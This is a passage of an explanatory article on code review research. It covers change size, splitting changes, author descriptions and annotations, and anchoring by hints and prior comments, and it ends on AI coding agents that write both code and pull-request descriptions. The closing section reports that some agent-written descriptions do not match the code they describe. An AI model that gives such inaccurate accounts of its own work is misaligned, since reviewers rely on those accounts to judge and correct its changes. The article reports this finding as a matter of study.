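Rahman's version also refers to bugs in general, although the effect was clear for only one of the two. For the shipping mistake, 26 of 50 people (52%) found it in the first file and 24 of 56 (43%) in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this mistake is easier to spot without much thought, because experienced programmers habitually check for the missing command. A reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation to notice the discount mistake. The suggestion makes sense, but the experiment was too small to show that position matters more for one kind of mistake than for the other.

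The researchers also recorded what was on each participant's screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Time on screen doesn't directly measure reading, but the difference suggests that people gave the last file less attention. When the researchers asked whether the position of the discount mistake had influenced their chances of finding it, 73% said no, and reviewers who don't notice this tendency are unlikely to correct for it.

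This experiment did not vary size, but it helps to explain why size might matter. The first and last files were unrelated, so reviewers did not have to remember one to find the defect in the other. Reviewers can therefore miss more defects toward the end of a change even when each defect is contained in a single file. The longer a change is, the more of it comes late in the review. Project histories show a similar pattern, with fewer comments on later files. Fregnan and colleagues mention declining attention and exhausted working memory as possible reasons, but did not test which is right. Five files are too few to tell whether the decline would continue through a change with 20.

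### Splitting one change into two

If reviewers do worse on large changes, the obvious remedy is to split them. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The code came from JPacman, a Pac-Man game that Delft University of Technology uses for teaching. Participants first added three small features to get to know the code. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, which gave one enemy new behavior and reorganized code that all the enemies share. The researchers had planted three defects in the change. Half of the participants received it as one pull request, and the other half received two, one for the new behavior and one for the reorganization.

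| | One pull request | Two pull requests | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | Easily (p = 0.6) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | Less easily (p = 0.03) |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | Yes (p = 0.4) |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | Easily (p = 0.66) |

Each group of 14 people had 42 chances to find a defect. The group with two pull requests found slightly fewer defects and took about as long. They also raised fewer false alarms, such as claiming that only one class used a certain method when several others did. Di Biase and colleagues concluded from screen recordings that people with separate pull requests looked up the surrounding code more often, which may have kept them from raising false alarms.

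The false-alarm result is based on seven comments. It is also the only clear difference in performance among several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests they ran. With enough comparisons, one will probably look significant by chance. The result justifies repeating the experiment, but it does not prove that splitting changes makes reviewers more accurate.

The finding that splitting a change did not help reviewers find more defects is also uncertain. A rough calculation from each group's average and variation suggests that splitting could lead reviewers to find, on average, anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more of the three defects. An improvement of 0.4 would raise effectiveness by about 12 percentage points, which many teams would welcome. The experiment makes a much larger benefit unlikely for a 100-line change, but splitting may help more with larger changes.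 Di Biase and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Tao and Kim, students performed better on review tasks when unrelated changes were separated, and took about as long.

Even a larger experiment might not reproduce the advantage that Baum and colleagues found for small changes. Their small change carried out a small, complete task, and a reviewer could understand it without reading anything else. A 30-line piece of a 490-line change may make sense only together with the other pieces, and splitting can separate the two halves of a delocalized defect, as in the free-shipping example. Di Biase's team avoided this problem by separating two tasks with different purposes. Baum and colleagues leave open what happens when changes can be kept small only by dividing the work in an "unnatural" way.

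Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. In di Biase's experiment, one person read both pull requests in a single session, so attention could have declined over 100 lines in either group. Giving the pieces to different reviewers, or to the same reviewer on different days, might work better. Neither experiment tested this, and different reviewers would each see less of the whole change.

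Participants were highly effective on the small change, but they also spent more time per line on it. They spent 8.5 minutes on its 31 lines, or about 16 seconds per line, compared with 24 minutes on the refactoring, or about three seconds per line. At the slower pace, the refactoring would have taken about two and a quarter hours. If a team splits such a change into 16 pieces but still allows only 24 minutes in total, reviewers will have no more time per line than before.

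## What do reviewers use the author's description for?

Reviewers can learn about a change from its author as well as from the code. Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft used many means to understand changes, and that their review tools met few of their needs in doing so. The tools do offer a place for the author's description, which may save a reviewer much of the work of figuring out a long change line by line if it is accurate and contains the information the reviewer lacks.

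### What the diff leaves out

A diff shows what the author changed, but usually not why. Without the description of the online shop's change, the reviewer would have had no reason to object to a shipping charge on orders of exactly 50 euros. The diff also doesn't show why the owners chose that limit, whether the developer rejected another solution, or whether anyone tried the new function on a real order.

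In *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012) asked 180 developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft what they most need to know about a change. Participants rated 15 questions from published research for importance and for how hard they were to answer, on scales from 0 to 3. The reason for the change was rated most important. Four other questions also averaged above 2 for importance: whether the change is complete, whether it is correct, whether it harms the program's design and whether it breaks code elsewhere.

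The reason for a change was also one of the easiest things to find out, which surprised the researchers. They interviewed 23 of the participants about this by email, and 19 agreed that the reason was easy to find under certain conditions. For 17 of those 19, the condition was an informative description. Three others thought the reason could be hard to find because descriptions are often poor or missing. One had reviewed a change that was described as "refactor code" but did much more, and could only guess whether the author wanted to speed up the code, make it more readable or prepare for a new feature.

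Al Safwan (2018), in *Unfolding the Rationale for Code Commits*, cites research in which developers found the reasons for changes quite difficult to discover. The two findings are compatible because Al Safwan writes about developers who search a project's history, whereas a reviewer reads the description when it is new and can still ask the author. One of Tao's interviewees remarked that descriptions and bug reports tend to get separated from the code once other people take it over.

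Only one question, whether the change breaks code elsewhere, scored above 2 for both importance and difficulty. A description helps much less with this question. Authors know why they made a change, so reviewers can usually trust their explanation. But an author who writes that nothing else is affected may be wrong, and a reviewer who accepts the statement has skipped part of the review. The shop's developer presumably believed that order totals were in euros and could have described the change as safe in good faith.

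### What reviewers ask the author

Reviewers' written questions also indicate what information they lack. In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) examined 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from the Android operating system, OpenStack (cloud software) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). They sorted the questions into seven groups.

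Reviewers asked by far the most questions about whether a different solution would work. Their next most common questions were to check whether they had understood the change correctly, followed by questions about the reasons for the change or for a particular design choice. They less often asked about the surrounding code, whether part of the change was necessary, who had the expertise to solve a problem, or whether the author could split the change.

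A good description could answer many of these questions in advance. For example, an author who has tried the obvious alternative can explain why it failed. Participants in Tao's survey also mentioned wanting to know about other possible solutions. But many questions about alternatives are really suggestions, so descriptions would help less than you'd expect from the number of questions. Pascarella and colleagues noticed that authors often adopted the proposed solution without replying.

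Counting questions also understates how much reviewers rely on descriptions, because reviewers don't ask for information the author has already provided. The count also misses questions asked outside the review tool. When the researchers discussed their results with three software quality consultants, one said he would walk over to the colleague who wrote the change. The reason for a change could therefore be the most important information for reviewers, as Tao's participants rated it, even if reviewers ask about other things more often.

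One of the four project reviewers Pascarella's team interviewed reads the author's message first to find out why the author made the change. If the message is little more than "fix these things", he has to ask what was broken. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also reports that reviewers first ask what the author is trying to do, and turn to the project's list of reported bugs and requests when the message doesn't help. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), a missing rationale is a frequent cause of confusion for reviewers.

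### Where reviewers look

People may not review code the way they say they do. Ford, Behroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Code Itself*, therefore had 42 participants from an advanced computer science course wear eye-tracking glasses while reviewing pull requests. Each participant saw an invented teammate's profile page and a short change to a tic-tac-toe program. The change was correct for some participants and had a bug for others.

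The researchers analyzed the eye movements of 20 participants. On average, the participants spent 57% of their viewing time on the code, 32% on other technical information (such as the author's earlier contributions), and 10% on social information (such as the author's name and picture). All 20 looked at the picture, but only one mentioned afterward having considered it.

The pull request had a title but no description beyond it. Everyone looked at the title, which took up an average of about 5% of viewing time, with a range from less than 1% to 18%. That average is high for a few words. Rasgorshek (2024), in an undergraduate thesis that also used eye tracking, found that the most viewed parts of a pull request were the title, the comments and the number of added lines.

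These experiments show that reviewers notice the author's label for a change, but don't show how reviewers use it. After reading a title, a reviewer may check the code against it or assume that the code matches. Ford and colleagues caution that looking at something doesn't prove that it affected the decision.

### Which descriptions go with acceptance

Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, compared the content of descriptions with what happened to the changes. They collected 22 guides to writing descriptions and identified eight elements that the guides recommend. They then used the language model Llama 3.1 to find these elements in the descriptions of about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects on GitHub.

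| Element | What the author provides | Share of pull requests | Odds of merging when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal of the change | 55% | No clear difference |
| Reason | Why the change is necessary | Not analyzed | Not analyzed |
| Code explanation | Details of the changed code | 55% | 12–21% higher |
| Link | The related bug report or request | 45% | No clear difference after adjustment |
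| Feedback type | The kind of feedback wanted | 16% | 64–72% higher |
| Reading order | The order in which to read the files | 6% | No clear difference |
| Tests | How the author tested the change | 14% | No clear difference |
| Screenshots | Pictures of visible changes | Not analyzed | Not analyzed |

The lower number in each range comes from a simple comparison within projects. The higher one also adjusts for factors such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether they are a core member of the project.

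Most elements of the description had a negligible relation to merging and to other outcomes, such as the number of comments and the time until the pull request closed. The six elements the researchers analyzed accounted for less than 1% of the variation in merge decisions, while differences between projects accounted for over 20%.

The two clear results are also smaller than they sound. Pirouzkhah and colleagues write that pull requests with a feedback request are 64 to 72% "more likely" to be merged, but these figures are increases in the odds. If reviewers accept 80% of pull requests without a feedback request, 72% higher odds would raise that rate to about 87%. The 21% higher odds for a code explanation would raise an 80% rate to about 83%.

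Pull requests that asked for feedback waited longer for a first response, drew more comments and took longer to close. Pirouzkhah and colleagues think that asking for specific feedback leads reviewers to engage more deeply, which makes a merge more likely. But authors who ask for feedback may also be more willing to keep revising until the reviewer is satisfied, rather than give up, and the analysis does not measure this persistence.

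The researchers also surveyed developers. Of the 57 who gave valid responses, 60% considered descriptions very or extremely important. Respondents most consistently valued the purpose, the reason and links to related issues. A request for a particular kind of feedback was among the elements they least often considered important. The merge data might lead one to expect almost the opposite. The respondents were volunteers, so developers who care about descriptions may be overrepresented, and 81% were in Europe.

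The survey and the merge data can both be right. Knowing the purpose of a change may help a reviewer accept good changes and reject bad ones, and these effects could cancel out in the overall merge rate. The title may also have already stated the purpose, so leaving it out of the description would make little difference. Some developers valued descriptions as a record for people who work on the code later, a benefit that doesn't depend on the review.

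The biggest gap in the results is the reason for a change, which Tao's participants rated the most important thing to know. The researchers checked the language model's labels by hand for 100 descriptions. On average, 85% of the elements it labelled were present, but only 30% of the reasons were, so the researchers left reasons out of the analysis. Errors in the remaining labels may have hidden some weaker relations.

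The project data also end in June 2019, before AI systems wrote many descriptions. The study did not measure how many defects reviewers found, so it can't show whether any element made reviews more effective.

### Changes that reviewers ignore

Pirouzkhah and colleagues included only pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. Their sample therefore excludes any change that went unreviewed because of a poor description, and the description might matter a great deal in such cases.

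In *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers*, Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues studied 230,090 changes and found that, depending on the project, 16% to 66% had at least one invited reviewer who did not respond. They cite earlier research by a member of their team on 196,712 reviews in Android, Qt and OpenStack, which found that the length of a description was related to whether a change attracted reviewers and discussion. That research advises authors to write a descriptive title and explain the change if they want reviewers to take part.

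This is again only an association. Authors who write one-line descriptions may also submit changes that interest nobody, and the same research found that past participation was a significant indicator of whether a change would get little attention. But a reviewer with several requests waiting could plausibly start with the easiest to understand. If so, a description can affect how well people review a change by affecting how many of them open it.

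### Informed or persuaded?

If explaining the code does cause reviewers to accept more changes, it may do so by helping them see that the code is correct or by making them confident enough to stop checking. The acceptance rate would rise either way, so it can't show which happened.

In an invented example, a team reviews 100 changes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Without explanations, its reviewers accept 70 of the 100.

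| | No explanation | Explanation informs | Explanation persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 75 | 64 |
| Faulty changes accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty share of accepted changes | 14% | 6% | 20% |

In both cases, explanations raise the number of accepted changes from 70 to 80. Informed reviewers accept five faulty changes, while persuaded reviewers accept 16. Persuaded reviewers accept 80% of the sound changes and 80% of the faulty ones, so their decisions no longer depend on whether the code is right. A project's merge records contain only the "Total accepted" row, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

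One description can also have both effects. The shop's description exposed one mistake, but once the code matched the description, the reviewer approved the change without noticing that the totals were in cents. The match may have reassured the reviewer enough to stop looking, or the reviewer might never have looked in the other file anyway.

Reviewers at Cisco found few defects in the changes that developers had annotated, but this result is similarly ambiguous. The developers may have removed defects while preparing the code, or the reviewers may have missed more of them.

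To separate the two effects, researchers need to know which changes are faulty, as they did in Ford's experiment. Of the 20 participants whose eye movements were analyzed, 11 saw the change with the bug. Six rejected it, four accepted it and one could not decide. Ford and colleagues did not vary the description. If they had given a description to a random half of the participants, they could have compared how often each half accepted the faulty change and the correct one. A description that informs should widen the gap between the two acceptance rates, and one that merely persuades should raise both. However, 11 people would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

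An experiment could also attach an accurate description to some copies of a change and a misleading one to others. Reviewers who check the description against the code should object more often when the description is misleading. If reviewers accept both versions equally often, they are probably either trusting the description or not reading it. A third group of reviewers, given no description, would help distinguish these two explanations.

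Researchers can get weaker evidence from project records by linking reviews to later bugs. Thongtanunam did this in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact* for reviewers who can see earlier votes. The share of reviewers who voted in line with those votes was related to how prone the change was to defects, although the characteristics of the change and the overall amount of reviewing mattered more. The same method could show whether accepted changes with a code explanation lead to fewer bugs than those without one.

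Such a comparison would have to account for authors' choices about what to explain. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that authors were more likely to explain complex code, and less likely to explain code if they were busy or had already submitted many pull requests. Complex code probably contains more bugs, so accepted changes with explanations could cause more trouble later even if every explanation had improved the review. Randomly assigning which reviewers get an explanation avoids this problem.

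## Can an author's explanation make reviewers find less?

In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, authors annotated their changes before anyone else looked at them. In messages to the reviewers, separate from any comments in the code, they explained how the code was structured and why they had written it that way. Smart Bear called this "author preparation". According to the AgileConnection article, reviewers found barely any defects in these changes, a result Smart Bear had not expected.

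Conley quotes more detail from the company's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. No annotated review had more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines, while other reviews had up to 130. The most common number for annotated reviews was zero, but finding nothing was normal at Cisco, so the annotated reviews differed from the others in having no high counts.

### Two explanations for the same record

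Smart Bear considered two opposite explanations. Authors who explain their code to a colleague have to retrace their steps, so they may notice their own mistakes and fix them before the review. Alternatively, reviewers may play what the article calls "a matching game", checking only that the code matches the author's remarks. In the article's example, an author points out that a line calls a certain function, and the reviewer confirms that it does without asking whether it should.

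Both explanations can produce the same review record. Suppose a change starts with ten defects, and reviewers normally find 60% of the defects in the code they review. When the author has annotated the change, they find only 1.2 defects on average.

| | No annotation | Authors fixed the defects | Reviewers missed the defects | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
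| Fixed by the author before review | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Present at review | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Effectiveness | 60% | 60% | 12% | 23% |
| Found by reviewers | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Escaped | 4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 4 |

If authors fixed eight defects themselves, 0.8 escape, compared with 8.8 (11 times as many) if they fixed none. The review tool records 1.2 defects in both cases.

The last column shows the break-even point, where authors fix 4.8 defects, reviewers become much less effective, and as many defects escape as without annotation. If authors fix six, reviewers must have found 30% of the remaining four, half their usual effectiveness, yet only 2.8 defects escape. So annotation could seriously bias reviewers and still be worth doing. A team that wants better software might accept that bias, but it should not then treat a clean review as strong evidence that the code is right.

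The annotated changes may also have had fewer defects for other reasons. Careful developers are probably more likely to annotate their code and to write it well. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, warned in his interview with Dr. Dobb's that defect counts depend on the situation. A team may give its riskiest code to its best developers and review it with extra care, so those developers appear to make the most mistakes. If authors at Cisco mostly annotated routine changes, reviewers would have found few defects in them anyway. But they may instead have mostly annotated complex changes, since Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that descriptions are more common for those.

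Smart Bear defined defects broadly, so the lower count may have a more harmless explanation. Cohen mentioned that reviewers often ask for a better comment in the code, and the resulting edits counted as defects. If an annotation already answers a reviewer's question, the reviewer may not ask for a better comment, and the number of defects found falls although nobody has missed a fault in the program's behavior. Jack Ganssle, a consultant who reviewed the book in *Code Inspection Book* for Dr. Dobb's, accepted that explaining code helps authors find their own mistakes, but complained that the book does not make clear how annotating differs from decent commenting.

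### How Smart Bear chose between them

Smart Bear's analysts read a sample of the reviews for signs that reviewers were thinking for themselves. In many cases, reviewers argued with the author's remarks, or looked at other parts of the code and considered the consequences there. The article concludes that the evidence clearly favors the view that authors had fixed their own mistakes. The book, as Conley quotes it, only presumes that the authors' self-review is the cause.

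It is unclear how many annotated reviews the analysts read. According to the article, they drew 300 at random from the roughly 375 reviews with author preparation (15% of 2,500), so they would have read about four-fifths of them. But according to Conley's summary of Chapter 5 of the book, the 300 came from all 2,500 reviews, so only about 45 would have been annotated.

These can't both describe one sample of annotated reviews, because the 300 reviews in the book averaged 32 defects per 1,000 lines and no annotated review had more than 30. Either Smart Bear drew two samples of the same size, or the article describes the sample wrongly and the conclusion is based on about 45 annotated reviews.

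Even 45 reviews would be enough to show that the low defect counts were not luck. In the sample as a whole, 61% of reviews found no defects. If the 45 had followed the same pattern, about 18 would have found some defects and about 15 would have found more than 30 per 1,000 lines, but none found that many. The cause is harder to establish, and a larger sample would not have helped much with that.

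Signs of independent thought show only that reviewers had not stopped thinking altogether. A reviewer whose effectiveness had dropped from 60% to 23% would still dispute some of the author's remarks and comment on other lines. Detecting a partial loss would require comparing how often reviewers did this in annotated and unannotated reviews of similar changes, and neither account includes that comparison. Reading the discussions more closely would not reveal the loss, because they contain no record of defects that nobody noticed.

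Conley doubted Smart Bear's conclusion. From experience, he expected reviewers to be less inclined to disagree when someone guides them through a change and the explanation sounds solid. He wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines authors had annotated. Those numbers would help, but a low rate could also mean that authors had checked these lines most carefully. Later bug fixes would be better evidence, because if reviewers had missed most of the defects in annotated changes, many of the serious ones should have surfaced after release.

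An author can also mislead reviewers by leaving something out, even by accident. The book describes "over-the-shoulder" reviews, in which the author walks a colleague through the code. Smart Bear often saw authors finish such a review, look at the list of files they had submitted and find one that they had forgotten changing and the reviewer had not seen.

### Does a hint change how people judge code?

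Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested whether information that accompanies code influences its readers through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial value when making an estimate. They asked 206 students and 50 professionals (including six researchers) to rate how hard a short piece of code was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Before seeing the code, some participants read that an expert system (which did not exist) had rated it 3, others read that the rating was 8, and a control group received no rating.

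The researchers used one easy and one hard piece of code, and each participant saw only one of them. Combining students and professionals gives these average ratings:

| | Told "3 out of 10" | No rating | Told "8 out of 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder code | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Easier code | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

For the harder code, the invented rating shifted people's own ratings by about a point and a half. The pattern was less clear for the easier code, which people rated hardest when they saw no invented rating. Overall, the invented rating had a statistically clear effect, but it was much smaller than the effect of the code itself.

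Wyrich and colleagues conclude that the hint affects students and professionals alike. The evidence for professionals is thin, because only five of them read that the harder code was a 3 and only two read that the easier code was an 8. The experiment found no difference between the groups, but it could easily have missed one.

It is also unclear whether a false impression of difficulty makes anyone a worse reviewer. Participants knew that the code contained no bugs, and they were not tested on how well they understood it. Wyrich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 43 students in which an invented score next to the code had a large effect on ratings but none on comprehension. A description that calls a change simple may therefore make it feel simpler without making the reviewer understand it less. The danger would be that reviewers spend less time on code they believe is easy,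 and neither experiment shows whether they do.

### Do other people's comments narrow the search?

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, did measure how many bugs reviewers found. They expected that a comment about one bug would help reviewers find similar bugs but distract them from other kinds. Each of 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed one of two changes. Both changes contained three planted bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. For about half of the developers, the page already showed an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs.

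In one change, the comment was about a missing input value that would make the program fail. Reviewers seldom look for this kind of bug because they assume other code has already checked the input. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual situation that the code handled wrongly.

| Bug still to find | Comment shown | No comment | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another missing value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | < 0.001 |
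| Different bug in the same change | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.28 |
| Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.34 |
| Different bug in the same change | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.73 |

The comment about a missing value made reviewers about five times as likely to find the other missing-value bug. The remaining three comparisons show no clear effect. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from others. They see no reason to hide earlier comments from reviewers.

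This is good evidence against a very large distraction effect, but a moderate one remains possible. Reviewers who saw a comment were somewhat worse at finding the different bug in both changes. A rough calculation puts the average loss at 10 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 9. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment with the same proportions would have found a statistically significant but trivial effect, but a loss of 10 points would matter to a team that relies on review to catch bugs.

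Another difference is that the comments in this experiment reported a problem, whereas an author's annotations usually explain why the code is right. Someone who has just read about one bug has reason to suspect others. However, each change also came with tests, which could reassure the participants. When the researchers asked why they had missed bugs, some said they had assumed that the tests covered all the corner cases. That is only their explanation after the fact, but it is the kind of effect that Conley feared from annotations.

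*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) found stronger signs that existing comments narrow reviewers' search. In the study, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. They worked without help in a third of the reviews. In another third, they started from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit, shorten or extend. In the rest, the researchers gave them a review that identified every planted problem and told them an AI had written it.

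Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone. The median was 50% in both groups, although ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% on average. If developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, matching the rate of those working alone, their total would have been about 71%. The actual 50% suggests that they found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed.

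That calculation is rough, partly because it mixes an average with medians. ChatGPT may also have missed the problems that are hardest for people to find, though not all the problems it missed were obscure. In one program that converts numbers, it overlooked code that used base 8 where hexadecimal needs base 16. The locations of the comments also suggest that ChatGPT's review guided people's attention. Across all the reviews, developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review.

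Overall, developers found the same share of the planted problems with the AI reviews as without them. The statistical model also shows practically no difference, although the true odds of finding a problem could plausibly have been half as high or twice as high with ChatGPT's help. The reviews did not save time or make developers more confident. Developers may have saved effort on the problems that ChatGPT pointed out and used it to check ChatGPT's comments rather than to search elsewhere. Those with the AI reviews reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

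An author's annotations may similarly keep reviewers close to the annotated lines. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that leads reviewers through the author's explanations one by one before the review starts, to stop tired or inexperienced reviewers from skipping parts of a change. In a first test with three people, everyone used the guide and nobody skipped anything, but the researchers noted that it could bias what reviewers write. Participants in a later test complained that they could not comment while following the guide. The team kept this restriction because they wanted reviewers to understand the whole change first, so reviewers go through all of the author's explanations before they can record an objection. The researchers left the effect on bias for future research.

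### What happens when the explanation is poor?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an explanation can mislead programmers. An assertion is a statement of what must be true when a program reaches a certain point, for example that an order total is never negative. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-generated assertions of varying quality were correct and complete, and studied how plain-language explanations affected their answers.

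Explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor ones could make people more confident but less accurate, with 42% lower odds of a correct judgment (p = 0.037). If programmers normally judged 70% of the assertions correctly, this would lower the figure to about 58%. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is only moderately strong, but because confidence rose, people would have had little chance of noticing that the explanation had misled them.

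According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), experiments with AI decision aids have also found that explanations can make people rely on the AI more, whether or not it is right. However, a programmer judging an assertion has a specific statement to check, while someone reviewing a change must also notice problems that nobody has mentioned.

### The experiment that is missing

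An experiment with planted defects and randomly assigned descriptions could show whether descriptions make reviewers less effective. For the online shop's change, four versions might look like this:

| Description | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Absent | No description |
| Neutral | "Free shipping for orders of 50 euros or more." |
| Favorable | The neutral text, plus "This is a simple, low-risk change." |
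| Wrong | The neutral text, plus "The total always arrives in euros." |

The change has two defects. It charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the total arrives in cents. If the neutral description informs reviewers, more of them should find the 50-euro mistake with it than with no description. The favorable description adds praise but no details about the code, so if reviewers find fewer defects with it than with the neutral one, the praise is the likely reason.

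The wrong version could make reviewers either less or more likely to find the defect. Reviewers who trust it will have less reason to look at the function that passes the total, but it will lead those who check it straight to the defect, and they might find it more often than people who read the neutral version. An experimenter should therefore also record which files reviewers open. They should count false alarms too, because a description that makes people accept everything would reduce both false alarms and the number of real defects found.

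Each description should appear with both a small and a large change. The same defects should occur in both changes, as the swapped values did in Baum and colleagues' experiment. If reviewers rely on the author's description when the code is too long to read carefully, the favorable and wrong descriptions should do more harm in the large change. If they do equal harm in both, keeping changes small would not protect reviewers from a misleading description.

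No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest in design is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the page described the author as a junior or senior developer and whether it said the author had used AI. The author's described seniority biased the ratings, but the statement about AI did not. The page also showed the code's purpose, but the researchers did not vary it.

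*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) also comes close to answering this question. It tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code with and without a label attributing it to an AI. Reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but examined it in much the same way. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether anyone found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Research on descriptions, like that of Pirouzkhah and colleagues, has mostly measured outcomes other than whether reviewers find faults. For example, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work on AI-written descriptions that measured reviewers' engagement and merging.

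One reason for the gap may be the number of reviews such an experiment needs. An experiment comparing two descriptions needs about 170 reviews with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45% in the share of reviewers who find a particular defect. Testing whether a drop of that size occurs only in large changes takes about four times as many reviews in total, or nearly 1,400. Planting several defects in each change and asking each person for several reviews would reduce the number of people needed, but probably not to the 85 in Spadini's experiment.

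A company could run a cheaper test during ordinary work. Authors would annotate their changes as usual, and the review tool would show the annotations to one of each change's two reviewers, chosen at random. Both would review the same code, so mistakes the author had already fixed couldn't explain a difference between them. If the reviewers who saw the annotations found fewer serious defects on average, the annotations would be the cause. To learn how many mistakes authors catch by annotating, the company would also have to choose at random which authors annotate, then compare the defects left in annotated and unannotated code.

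## What changes when an AI agent writes both the code and its description?

Developers at Cisco who annotated a change for its reviewers had to reread their own code, and may have fixed mistakes as they did. An AI coding agent, which carries out a programming task in many steps with little supervision, can write the code, describe it and open a pull request before any person has read the result. Even a clear, detailed description is therefore no longer a sign that somebody has looked at the code. Reviewers also have more code to read than they did a year ago.

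### More code to review

At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the average change that people merged grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, the average developer submitted about three times as much code as the year before (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). Reviewers looked at a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

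How much agents lengthen each change is less certain. DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew 64%, from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, which is still fairly small. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared companies before and after they adopted AI agents. The August version covers 718 companies and estimates that agents raised the number of lines by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The November version covers 655 companies and puts the increases at 44% and 35.7%, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Both pairs of figures imply that the average pull request became only about 6% longer.

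The figures from Meta and DX include the effects of everything that changed in a year, while Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adoption alone, averaged over heavy and light users of agents. In all these sources, the amount of code to review increased. But most of the increase could be extra pull requests of ordinary length, which would strain reviewers' time more than their ability to follow a single change.

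Companies seem to have responded by reviewing for longer. According to Woodruff's summary of the November data, pull requests took 56.1% longer to gain approval and drew 38.6% more comments each. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams end up approving changes without scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. However, reviewers may be commenting more because the code is worse, and bug reports can come long after the code that causes them. Woodruff also suspects that these companies are more disciplined than most, since they all pay for software to analyze their engineering teams.

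In open-source projects, by contrast, reviews have become less detailed even where there is no visible use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in projects for AI research. Human reviewers wrote fewer and fewer comments per 1,000 lines, including on pull requests with no trace of AI. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan concludes that the decline reflects a wider trend. However, AI use often leaves no trace, so some of the comparison projects may also have had AI-written code.

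Many reviewers now use AI to cope with the volume. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then received 2,590 survey responses from its staff. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing. They reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than the others did, probably because people with long queues are the most likely to try AI. Yet 78% of those asked said AI had made their reviews better, and 68% said it had made them faster. These answers are compatible if the number of pull requests grows faster than AI shortens each review. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

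### How often does the description fail to match the code?

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents in open-source projects. It found high message-code inconsistency, meaning a large mismatch between the description and the actual change, in 406 of them (1.7%).

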